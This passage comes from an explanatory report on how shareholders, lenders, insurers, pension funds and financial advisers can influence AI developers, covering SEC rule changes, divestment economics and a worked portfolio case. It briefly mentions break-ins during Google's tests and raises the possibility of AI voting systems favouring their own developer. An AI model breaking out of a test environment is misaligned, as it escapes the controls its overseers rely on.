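The much bigger fall, from 21.4% to 9.8%, is harder to explain. Weaker proposals, political pressure and better disclosure could each have contributed. Disclosure could matter because an investor has less reason to demand a report from a company that has begun to publish one. Founder control alone can't explain the fall, because Alphabet's and Meta's founders had most of the votes in all three years.

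Support looks stronger across the whole market and when insiders' votes are excluded. Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of those won more than 30%. Many investors are evidently willing to support some AI proposals, but even these results are well short of a majority.

### The SEC stops refereeing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked SEC staff whether they would object. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, called the staff a "fair arbiter" in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) and complained that the SEC had changed the system without consulting the public.

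On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming season, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff didn't check whether that was true. Keel, May and colleagues explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the staff stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026. A company that plans to exclude a proposal must still notify the SEC and the proposer, and give its reasons, at least 80 days before it files its final voting materials.

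A proposer who thinks an exclusion is unlawful now has to sue or give up. Six sued in the 2026 season, which is a lot for this rule. It had produced little more than 30 lawsuits since the 1960s, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025).

Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* reports that companies filed over 100 fewer exclusion notices than the year before, while shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals. But companies disproportionately excluded new and revised proposals. AI proposals are especially vulnerable because many raise subjects the staff never ruled on.

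The staff's absence can change whether shareholders get to vote on a proposal, as Amazon's case shows. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects. The staff agreed with Amazon on five, the proposers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether a company has to print a shareholder's proposal.

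In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC argues that its main reason for proposing to rescind the rule is that it exceeds the powers Congress gave the Commission in 1934. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), SEC chairman Atkins denies any attempt to silence shareholders. He thinks states should decide what shareholders may vote on, and expects them to compete for companies by writing sensible rules. The SEC also argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the federal rule has held back the development of state law.

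Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replies that decades of court rulings support the rule (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes*, 2026). In *Lobby Day* (2026), the shareholder activist James McRitchie objects that boards can often change a company's bylaws without asking shareholders, so leaving the matter to the bylaws may mean leaving it to the board.

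McRitchie also criticizes the SEC's cost-benefit calculations. The Commission expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. McRitchie cites research in which the passage of a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price. That is weak support for AI proposals, which involve different requests and haven't come close to passing at the companies that matter most.

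A cost of $49,000 is negligible for Amazon. Supporters of abolition can still object that a shareholder with $2,000 of shares makes all the others pay for her cause, and that more than 90% of the votes at the three companies went against AI proposals in 2026. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether a losing proposal can achieve anything. Defenders of these proposals think it can, because the prospect of a public vote gives a company a reason to negotiate beforehand. Microsoft agreed to its human rights assessment without losing a vote. If companies could keep every proposal off the ballot, they would also have less reason to answer the private letters.

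A second part of the SEC's plan, which has received less attention, would give managers more power over the voting cards that other shareholders return. A shareholder could still present a proposal at the meeting without the company's help, but managers would have more power to use those cards to vote on it. Suppose shareholders return cards carrying 800 million votes, and the holders of 50 million tick a box to withhold this power. Managers could then cast the other 750 million votes against a proposal that most of those shareholders had never seen.

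State rules might look like those in Texas, which already lets listed companies require anyone submitting a shareholder proposal to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes. A pension fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, but most individuals couldn't.

The rule is still in force. The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December, though it could do so before the 2027 season. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on climate risk, is among the groups asking the SEC to withdraw the plan. Congress could overturn a final decision, but only with President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

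### Voting against directors

Shareholders don't need Rule 14a-8 to vote against a director, because directors stand for election anyway. If the rule is removed, voting against directors will become a more important way to object.

The pension funds differ on who must be harmed before they act. San Francisco and Vermont act only after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, and San Francisco's policy rules out voting on AI oversight in most other circumstances. Railpen can act when the public is harmed, but only if the company's governance is also inadequate.

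The break-ins during Google's tests, for example, would not trigger the San Francisco fund's policy at Alphabet, because they did no obvious damage to the company's shareholders. Railpen could vote against the responsible director if it judged the effect on society egregious, but break-ins that caused little harm would probably not qualify. All three policies punish directors after the damage is done, which can deter carelessness about ordinary harms but is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

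*AI Stewardship in Motion* describes these policies but no case in which a fund used one to vote against a director. Where founders control the votes, other shareholders can't remove a director without the founders' support, but a large protest vote can still embarrass the director.

Investors who lose patience with a company can sell their shares. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir in 2024 over concerns that the company's AI-based policing tools supported Israeli surveillance of Palestinians.

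### Letting AI cast the votes

Large managers vote on far more resolutions than their staff can read. Most have relied on recommendations from two proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and ISS, which together have about 90% of the market. In December 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to curb the advisers' influence. The following month, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced that they were replacing them with internal AI systems. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, has suggested that AI agents could both recommend and cast votes.

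A small pension fund with two stewardship staff usually has to buy a standard voting policy. With an AI system, it could write down its own beliefs about AI safety and apply them when voting at every company in which it holds shares.

The risks are that the system gets facts wrong and that nobody can explain its votes. Suppose a manager casts 50,000 votes a year and the system gets 1% of them wrong. Those 500 mistakes will rarely change a result if they are scattered at random, but if they all come from misreading proposals about AI, the manager will be following the wrong policy on them without knowing it.

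Majority Action worries that systems trained mainly on past votes and ordinary financial measures will overlook portfolio-wide risks. For example, a system trained on the 2026 results would learn that investors nearly always reject AI proposals, and would keep voting against them for a fund that had just decided to put safety first. The fund could guard against this by having a person review every vote on AI. This would take little work, since only 18 such proposals went to a vote in 2025.

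A manager may also build its voting system on a model from one of the large developers. Investors might then use Google's software to help decide how to vote at Alphabet's annual meeting. Nobody has shown that a model's advice would favour its developer, but a manager would want to test for this before relying on the model to vote.

### When the investor is also a customer

Individuals can have this conflict too. In April 2026 Norwegian journalists noticed that Anthropic's website quoted Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's oil fund, praising its Claude model. Tangen called Claude "indispensable" and credited it with saving the fund's staff 213,000 hours of work, about what 118 full-time employees work in a year at 1,800 hours each.

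Nordseth (2026) reports in *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* that the fund's communications chief, Line Aaltvedt, admitted the fund had not thought the matter through and should have refused. Hans Petter Graver, a law professor at the University of Oslo, warned that Tangen might have disqualified the fund from buying AI services later, and that people could see the endorsement as unequal treatment of suppliers.

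Anthropic was still private then, so the experts worried mainly about purchasing. It listed in November, and a fund that tracks the world's stock markets is likely to own its shares, so the conflict now concerns stewardship too. Tangen also co-wrote the expectations by which the fund would judge Anthropic.

There is no evidence that the fund has treated Anthropic leniently. Its staff may ask better questions because they use Claude every day. The chief executive's endorsement of Claude is harder to defend than the staff's use of it, because a stewardship officer who wanted to criticise Anthropic in public would have to contradict the chief executive.

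Investors can reduce the conflict by refusing to endorse products, keeping the people who buy software out of voting decisions, and publishing the reasons for each vote on a supplier. The last is probably the most useful, because clients could then check whether the fund holds Anthropic to the same standard as a developer whose products it doesn't use.

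## Refusing or conditioning capital

An investor that can't outvote a founder can still decide where its money goes. It can exclude a developer by refusing to hold the company's shares or bonds, or it can attach conditions to the money it supplies. The effect depends largely on whether the investor's money would have reached the developer at all.

### Old shares and new money

The hospital porter's $10 a month bought Alphabet shares in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares and bonds with one another. None of the money reached Alphabet, and selling the shares would take no money from it. In the primary market, a company sells new shares or bonds and keeps the proceeds. If a pension fund turns down $10 million of new OpenAI shares and nobody else wants them, OpenAI has $10 million less to spend on chips.

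Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, write that selling existing shares could still affect a company if the buyer used the votes to push for better conduct. That is unlikely, because someone who sells out of concern probably cares more about the company's conduct than the buyer does. The buyer's votes would also count for little if the founders control the company.

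The other way is through the share price. The seller may have to accept a lower price to attract a buyer, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it. A developer would then have to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raised, and some of its plans would no longer be worth the money.

### How much a boycott raises the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen's model has two kinds of investor. Some refuse to hold "dirty" shares, and the rest will hold anything at the right price. When the first group sells, the second ends up with more dirty shares than it would otherwise choose, and it wants a higher return for the extra risk. The increase is roughly

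*ΔR ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)*

(γ and ρ mean different things here from what they meant in the interest-rate formula.)

- *ΔR* is the extra yearly return that investors demand from the excluded companies, compared with the others, because of the boycott.
- *MRP* is the market risk premium, the return people expect from shares above that of a safe investment. The authors use 6%.
- *V* is the excluded companies' share of the market's value, 27% in their main case.
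- *γ* is the fraction of investors' wealth that joins the boycott, which they put at 2%. Dividing it by 1 − *γ* gives the amount that each remaining investor has to absorb.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the excluded shares and the rest, 0.93 in their data. At 1 the two groups would move in perfect step, investors would happily swap one for the other, and the boycott would have no effect.

With these numbers, Berk and van Binsbergen get an increase of 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), so a company whose investors wanted 8% a year would now have to offer 8.0044%. They think a boycott would need more than 80% of the market's money to change what companies do.

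They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible American shares between 2002 and 2021. Joining was associated with a 0.24% rise in share price, too small to distinguish from chance. Other economists have found bigger differences between what clean and polluting companies pay to raise money, so the size of the effect is still in dispute.

### The same formula for AI companies

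The table applies the formula using Caldecott's estimate that the big AI companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index. The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, set below 0.93 because these companies share the risk that AI will disappoint.

| Excluded share of the market | Investors who refuse | Correlation | Extra return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.3 basis points |
| 20% | 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 basis points |
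| 40% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.8 basis points |
| 20% | 33% | 0.8 | 21 basis points |

The large share of AI companies therefore makes little difference, since doubling it would only double an effect that is almost zero.

Two refinements raise the figure a little. The formula treats the excluded shares as no more volatile than the market. If AI shares are one and a half times as volatile, the second row's result rises to 2 basis points. Index funds also can't absorb what the boycotters sell, because they hold every company in fixed proportion. If they own 40% of the market (an invented figure), active investors have to buy everything the boycotters sell, and the 2 basis points become about 3.4. On the $79.4 billion Anthropic raised for itself in its offering, 3.4 basis points is $27 million a year, or about three and a half hours of its third-quarter revenue.

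The number of investors who refuse matters much more. If a third of investors refused, a company with steady profits and a required return of 8% would lose about 2.6% of its value, enough for its directors to notice. But a third is the highest estimate Berk and van Binsbergen found for the share of investors with any social or environmental concerns, and many of those investors like technology companies. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) describes how sustainable funds have built up large technology holdings since the early 2000s, when the industry seemed to raise few ethical problems.

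### Selling, voting or holding the better companies

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare selling shares with voting them. In their model, a company can pay to avoid doing harm, and investors put some weight on other people's welfare. An investor with a weight of 0.1 would give up 10 cents to spare others a dollar of harm.

The test environment in the earlier valuation cost the developer $200 million a year and saved it $80 million, a net cost *d* of $120 million. It also spared outsiders *h*, or $470 million. In a binding shareholder vote on this safeguard, a saver with $10,000 of shares in the $500 billion company would vote for it if she cared even slightly about strangers, because it would cost her $2.40 a year.

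Selling requires her to care far more about others. In the model, an investor never sells unless *λh* is at least three-quarters of *d*, which here means that a stranger's dollar must be worth at least 19 cents to her. (This is a loose application, because the model has many identical companies facing the same choice.) When she sells, she alone gives up a good return, while investors who don't care buy the shares and limit the fall in the company's value. If 30% of investors sell, the value of a dirty company falls by only 30% of the cost of reform. When a vote passes, every shareholder pays, including those who opposed it, as with a tax.

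The result depends on a majority of investors caring at least a little. If most don't care at all, selling is at least as good as voting. But selling never achieves the best outcome, and it can push companies into precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

The model assumes that shareholder votes are binding and that everyone can measure the harm. Neither assumption holds for AI developers. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the result depends mainly on his *λ*, the weight he gives to the welfare of others. This weakens the case for voting but doesn't strengthen the case for selling, because investors who don't object to the harm will still buy the shares.

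In *Socially Responsible Divestment*, Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022) consider an investor who buys shares in a company in a harmful industry only if it reforms. They point out that excluding the whole industry gives its companies no reason to improve, because a fossil fuel company that builds wind farms remains excluded. Being willing to hold the best company in the industry gives them a reason, but the reformed company can then raise more money, expand and do more harm. They therefore suggest excluding products whose harm is difficult to reduce, such as controversial weapons, and holding the better companies in industries where managers can reduce the harm.

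Three American charitable investors have tried the second approach with AI. According to Ellmen, the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million in 2024 because they thought its mission suited their own. The price has since risen about fiftyfold. The three investors bought their shares in a larger auction, and if the sellers were earlier investors, the money didn't go to Anthropic.

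This approach works less well when the investor sees only a rough signal of reform, such as a rating. A company may reform without its rating improving, so the investor has to promise to buy more when the rating does improve, which funds more expansion. Safety grades for AI developers are rough signals because they partly reward disclosure. Expansion is also a bigger worry in AI than in most industries because developers spend new money on more capable models.

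In the current version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues add that an investor can't commit in advance to how it will trade. An investor who cares very strongly about the harm a company does will exclude it even after good news, so managers don't believe a promise to spare companies that reform, and they don't reform. More disclosure can also discourage reform, because the share price then falls to reflect more of the reform's cost.

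In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) ask what happens if investors do change the cost of capital. They find that polluting companies become considerably more polluting when capital gets more expensive, since a company short of cash tends to choose whatever pays soonest. Clean companies hardly change when capital gets cheaper.

An AI developer in that position might cut its testing or rush a release. It might also buy fewer chips and train a less dangerous model. This second effect has no close parallel at a coal plant that is already running. No one knows which effect would be larger.

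| Work | Assumption | Fit with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | Many other investors will gladly buy the shares | Good for listed companies; weaker for private rounds that need billions from a few buyers |
| Broccardo and colleagues | Votes bind the company, and everyone knows the size of the harm | Poor |
| Edmans and colleagues | Companies can reform, investors see some sign of it, and new money pays for growth | Good on growth, doubtful on seeing reform |
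| Hartzmark and Shue | Companies short of money behave worse | Plausible, but their evidence is about pollution |

The first row matters most for a pension fund that holds ordinary listed shares. Selling Alphabet shares may be right for a fund whose members don't want to profit from the company, but the sale will hardly affect what Alphabet does.

### What venture investors can ask for

Berk and van Binsbergen expect new money to have more effect, but an investor achieves the most by funding projects that ordinary investors would turn down, because somebody else will usually fund a project that looks profitable. In AI, that might mean funding safety research that earns nothing.

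A developer that needs cash soon may accept conditions rather than look for another investor. Besides a board seat or a veto, a venture investor can ask for regular test results or limits on how the company spends the money. It can also pay in stages. Suppose a fund agrees to invest $500 million, with $300 million now and $200 million once an outside laboratory has tested the next model. If the developer releases the model untested, the fund can withhold the $200 million. That threat is less credible because the fund already owns $300 million of shares, which will lose value if the developer runs short of cash.

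Pension funds usually invest in private developers through a venture firm, which chooses the companies but typically puts up less than 5% of the money. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* identifies 182 pension funds that have invested in companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. The Centre, which campaigns on companies' human rights records, wants pension funds to write conditions into their contracts with venture firms or into side letters (separate agreements with a single investor). These conditions could require reports on military uses and checks on human rights, and ban certain investments.

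Venture firms may object that a passive investor shouldn't set such terms. The Centre answers that pension funds already negotiate fees and require firms to avoid certain companies, without gaining control of those firms. This answer is convincing, but a popular venture firm can raise money from less demanding investors instead.

These proposals concern war and surveillance. Investors who have made funding conditional on AI safety are hard to find, partly because venture contracts are private. The nearest well-known case is a 2017 grant of $30 million over three years from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board, which he held until 2021. Anthropic, by contrast, set the terms for its investors. It designed its trust itself, and investors bought shares knowing that the trustees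 would choose directors.

### Lenders to data centres

Lenders who finance a data centre mostly care about being repaid. They typically look for a tenant with good credit, a long lease, a secure supply of electricity, insurance on the building, and rent that exceeds the loan payments by a set margin. If payments are $1 billion a year and the contract requires a margin of 30%, the annual rent must be at least $1.3 billion.

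Many banks also follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing how the large projects they finance affect the environment and people nearby. It covers matters such as water, land and noise, but has little bearing on what a data centre tenant's AI models can do.

A lender could require a developer to follow its own published safety framework and treat a breach as a default. But lenders have little reason to ask for this, because the rent is due whether or not the models are safe. A fixed rent may even discourage caution, because a developer that stopped work for 90 days under the $1.3 billion lease would still pay about $320 million for computers it wasn't fully using.

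### Insurers leave AI out

Insurers pay only after something goes wrong, but they can set conditions in advance. In 2026 many American insurers began excluding AI from ordinary liability policies.

The wording comes from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out three clauses that an insurer can add to a general liability policy, all of them about generative AI:

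- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

The clauses became available in January. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use them or similar ones. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November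 the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

Businesses can't easily buy the missing cover elsewhere. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) found no replacement from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. Most policies still don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders are left to argue about coverage after an accident.

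So far insurers have excluded AI risks more often than they have priced them, which misses a chance to improve safety. If an insurer charged careless developers $30 million a year for cover and careful ones $15 million, a careless developer could save $15 million a year by improving. A blanket exclusion treats both alike, the same fault that Edmans and colleagues find in excluding a whole industry.

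An uninsured company has a strong reason to be careful, because it pays for its own accidents. ICCR (2026), a coalition of campaigning investors, warned Meta's shareholders that the company's insurers were refusing to cover claims over harm to children. Those claims are mainly about social media, but an AI developer without cover would also have to pay claims itself.

The clauses seem to affect deployers most, since the buyers of standard policies are ordinary businesses. A building contractor who has lost cover for AI might ask the developer to promise to pay for any damage its model causes. If enough customers insisted, the cost would move to the developer, which is best able to prevent the damage, though a contractor has little bargaining power against a company like Google.

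### Funds that have refused

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund, excluded SpaceX, the owner of xAI, on 4 June 2026, eight days before the company listed. The fund published its reasons in AkademikerPension's *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026):

- **Control.** Elon Musk would hold 85.1% of the votes with 42.5% of the economic interest, permanently, and nobody could dismiss him as chief executive without his consent.
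- **Workers.** SpaceX's Texas site had 4.3 injuries per 100 employees in 2024, six times the median for similar companies. SpaceX had also dismissed eight employees who criticised sexism and harassment at the company.
- **Price.** The fund thought SpaceX was worth at most $1 trillion, against an expected $1.8 trillion.

The safety of xAI's models wasn't among AkademikerPension's reasons for excluding SpaceX. The fund didn't try to talk to SpaceX first, because it considered such a tightly controlled company immune to shareholder pressure, a view its experience with Tesla supported. The exclusion also applies to the fund's outside managers. Anders Schelde, its investment chief, accepted that returns might differ from the market's for a while, calling this "a risk we are happy to live with" in European Pensions' *Denmark’s AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*.

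The Danish pension fund blacklisted SpaceX before the listing, so it was refusing to supply new money, but it was too small for this to matter, and SpaceX listed on schedule. The fund manages $25 billion, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX*. If it had put 2% of that into the offering, a generous assumption, it would have provided $500 million, or 0.7% of the $75 billion that SpaceX hoped to raise.

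ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, has sold its shares in Palantir, which were worth €825 million six months earlier. A Dutch newspaper's account of the sale, relayed by the Business and Human Rights Centre, describes Palantir's work for the American immigration service and the Israeli army. Like Storebrand's earlier sale, ABP's concerned what customers do with the software. The sale did not take back any money Palantir had raised by issuing the shares.

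In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to delay the share sale. This was a much weaker step than refusing to buy. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that Levine cited growing concerns about safety and security, and that Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic published its prospectus 11 days after the letter and listed in November.

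Funds find it harder to write rules about AI safety than about other subjects. NBIM, which manages Norway's oil fund, excludes companies for reasons such as producing coal or cannabis or violating human rights. An analyst can look up how much coal a company sells. To exclude developers for unsafe AI, a fund would need to define "unsafe" and then find out which companies meet the definition.

### Why an index fund can't easily refuse

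An index fund's mandate is to copy the index, so its manager can't leave out the AI companies without risking a very different return. Suppose AI companies make up 20% of the index and rise by 30% in a year, while everything else rises by 5%. The index returns 10%, and a fund without them returns 5%. Clients who paid for a copy of the index would be entitled to complain, even though leaving out the AI companies would have protected them if AI shares had crashed.

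A pension fund's trustees have more freedom because they choose the index. They can ask for a version that excludes certain companies and write it into the manager's mandate. A small fund may have to pay more for this or leave a cheap pooled fund it shares with other clients.

Fund companies sell ready-made alternatives when they expect demand. Stan (2026) reports in *New 'Ex-Elon' ETFs exclude Tesla and SpaceX from indexes* that Subversive ETFs filed to launch two such funds in July 2026, just after SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100. The funds would track that index and the S&P 500 without Elon Musk's companies. Buyers would avoid investing in xAI and Tesla's car business but would still own shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

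## What a financial adviser should do for a client

A saver with one index fund can't question Alphabet's board or turn down a share offering. If she worries about what her money supports, she will probably ask a financial adviser. The adviser must fit each recommendation to her goals and finances, whereas an asset manager runs one portfolio for thousands of people. The adviser has no shareholder vote, and so usually has even less influence over an AI developer than the manager does, but can ask the client what she wants.

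### American rules for advisers and brokers

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains what the Advisers Act's duties of care and loyalty mean for an individual client. The adviser must adopt the client's "goals, objectives, or ends", so if a client wants to avoid reckless AI developers, the advice can reflect that even if the adviser doesn't share the concern.

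An adviser should consider cost, but the SEC lets an adviser recommend a more expensive investment if its other features outweigh the cost in light of the client's objectives. The SEC gives the example of a private equity fund for an experienced client with a high tolerance for risk. The same reasoning should apply to a fund that excludes AI developers, if the client wants one.

Loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. For example, an adviser who charges 1% of assets a year loses $100 in annual fees for every $10,000 a client gives to charity, and should tell the client this before advising against a gift.

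Brokers, who typically earn commission on trades, follow a separate rule, eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, which requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. They must base the recommendation on her investment profile, which includes her age, taxes, tolerance for risk and "any other information the retail customer may disclose". A broker doesn't have to ask about AI, but it becomes part of the customer's profile if she mentions it.

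According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, brokers and investment advisers must always consider cost, including taxes and the expense of leaving an old investment. They should also compare reasonable alternatives before recommending one, and can't simply rely on their firm's approved list.

### The question European advisers must ask

Since August 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021) has required advisers in the EU to ask clients about their "sustainability preferences" when assessing what advice is suitable. Before then, researchers made 300 mystery-shopping visits in seven EU countries for 2DII's *Please Don't Let Them Be Misunderstood!*, and only 25% of advisers asked about environmental or social aims.

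The compulsory question is poorly suited to concerns about AI safety. A client can ask for a minimum proportion of investments that meet the EU's list of green activities, a minimum proportion of "sustainable investments" as EU law defines them, or products that take account of the main harms their investments cause. An adviser would probably record a concern about AI under the broad heading of social harms, then recommend a fund that checks companies' records on labour rights but has a large holding in Alphabet.

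A May review of 245 firms by the EU's markets regulator (ESMA, 2026) makes this outcome look likely. Some firms asked only about the kinds of product they already sold. Some treated clients who had a general interest in sustainability but no detailed preferences as having no preference at all. Many people worried about AI would come across as this kind of client.

If no available product meets the client's preferences, the adviser must let her adapt them before recommending something else. ESMA suggests showing her the closest products and explaining how well they match her preferences. For now it wants national regulators to talk to firms about their shortcomings rather than punish them, except for clear breaches or mis-selling.

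### British rules

British advisers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation suits the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and experience. Since 2023 the Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Britain left the EU before its compulsory question took effect and did not adopt it, but a client who says she cares about AI safety has stated an objective that her adviser must consider.

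The anti-greenwashing rule, in force since 31 May 2024, requires any reference to a product's sustainability characteristics to match the product and be clear, fair and not misleading, as Linklaters' *ESG quick guide UK SDR and anti-greenwashing rule* explains. Funds that qualify can choose one of four official labels, none of which is about AI. Advisers must give retail clients a fund's label and consumer disclosure, according to *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements (SDR) regime* from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator.

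### A worked case: how much AI does she own?

The doctor from the earlier example has $200,000 in a global index fund, outside her pension, and she worries about AI safety. The figures in her case are invented, except those taken from earlier sections.

Her adviser should start with the fund's full list of holdings, because the fund's name reveals little. Seven big AI companies make up about a fifth of the index, so she has $40,000 in them. Suppose the weights are these:

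| Company | Weight | Her money | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 4.5% | $9,000 | Develops models |
| Microsoft | 4% | $8,000 | Develops models; part-owner of OpenAI |
| Amazon | 2.5% | $5,000 | Develops models; part-owner of Anthropic |
| Meta | 1.5% | $3,000 | Develops models |
| SpaceX | 1% | $2,000 | Owns xAI |
| Nvidia and Broadcom | 6.5% | $13,000 | Mainly supply chips |

She therefore has $27,000 in companies that develop AI models. The adviser should also check whether the index has added Anthropic since the company listed in November.

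Some of her exposure is indirect. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. If it still does, the stake is worth about $340 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. If Microsoft is worth $4 trillion, about 8% of her Microsoft holding, or $675, is effectively a holding in OpenAI. She can't remove this exposure without selling her Microsoft shares.

Most of the $27,000 is invested in advertising, online shopping and office software, so her stake in AI development is smaller than $27,000. Her adviser should run the same check on her workplace pension, which may hold more of these companies than her own fund does.

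### What is she worried about?

"I'm worried about AI" can mean that she expects the shares to crash, that she doesn't want to profit from something dangerous, or that she wants developers to behave better. Each calls for different advice. Two questions help to separate them:

- *If these shares were certain to beat the market, would you still want to sell?* If not, her worry is mainly financial.
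- *If selling made no difference to what the companies do, would you still want to sell?* If so, she objects to profiting from them. If not, she wants to change what they do, and selling is a poor way to do it.

If a client's worry is financial, the adviser should give her ordinary financial advice. She may own more shares than she can afford to lose. Moving some money into bonds would then protect her better than removing seven companies, because a crash in AI shares would probably pull others down too. If she fears that AI will destroy the financial system, no portfolio will protect her from that.

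The adviser should write down the client's answers, because the compulsory European questions won't capture them. Altiorem's *Guidance and questionnaire for assessing client sustainability preferences and motivations* summarises advice that firms should ask about motives in simple language, and look at other providers' products if their own range doesn't match what the client wants.

### Her options and what they cost

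Suppose she paid $120,000 for the fund. Selling all of it would realise a gain of $80,000, on which a 15% tax would be $12,000. Her current fund charges 0.1% a year, and a fund without the seven companies charges 0.3%. The table also uses the earlier example of a year when AI companies rise by 30% and everything else by 5%.

| Option | Money in the seven companies | Extra yearly fee | Tax now | Result in that year, against the index | Likely effect on developers |
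|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fund and choose how it votes | $40,000 | None | None | Same | Very small |
| Tilt: move half to the other fund | $20,000 | $200 | $6,000 | $5,000 worse | Almost none |
| Exclude: move everything | None | $400 | $12,000 | $10,000 worse | Almost none |
| Keep the fund and give $1,000 a year to safety work | $40,000 | None | None | Same, less the gift | Uncertain, but the money reaches the work |

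If the seven companies halve in value and nothing else changes, excluding them saves the client $20,000 and tilting away from them saves her $10,000. Neither option is certain to lose money, but even if she doesn't intend it, both are bets that AI shares will do worse than the market.

The client might owe some of the tax later anyway, so not all of it is an extra cost. She can avoid it by starting with the funds in a retirement account, which American savers can usually switch without owing tax.

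**Voting** is cheapest if her present manager lets her choose a voting policy, as Vanguard and BlackRock have tried with individual investors. If she has to change funds, she may owe the full $12,000 in tax to gain a few votes at companies whose founders can outvote all other shareholders. Sizemore (2026) writes in *What the SEC's Shift on Shareholder Proposals Means for Investors* that the SEC's plan to rescind its shareholder proposal rule would add "new hurdles" for investors.

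An adviser should also check which companies a fund manager talks to. Hargreaves Lansdown's *How fund managers are engaging with AI governance* describes three British examples from the past few years. Fidelity International asked 31 Australian companies about AI and noticed that few discussed uses they would rule out. Schroders asked American health insurers whether AI influenced decisions on treatment. EdenTree pressed Vodafone to publish more about its safeguards, and Vodafone said that a formal policy was coming. This work is useful, but it concerns companies that use AI. A client who worries about what Google DeepMind will release next would be paying for engagement that doesn't address that worry.

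**Tilting and excluding** let her own less of what she objects to but, for the reasons given earlier, will do little else. She also has to decide whether her objection covers chipmakers, because excluding only the five developers would still leave her with $13,000 in Nvidia and Broadcom.

**Giving** is the only option that directly pays for safety work. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, $1,000 buys about two and a half days of work. The value of those days depends on whether the research is good and whether somebody else would have funded it. Most financial advisers aren't trained to judge either, but they can help with the tax. In the United States, a client can usually give a charity shares that have gone up in value without paying tax on the gain.

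The doctor was willing to give up $1,000 a year. If she wants developers to behave better, the adviser should suggest keeping the fund, choosing a voting policy if that is free, and giving the $1,000 away. If she can't bear to profit from these companies, excluding them is reasonable, and the $400 fee fits her budget. But the adviser must warn her that one good year for AI shares could cost her ten times what she agreed to give up.

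### What an adviser may claim about an "ethical AI" fund

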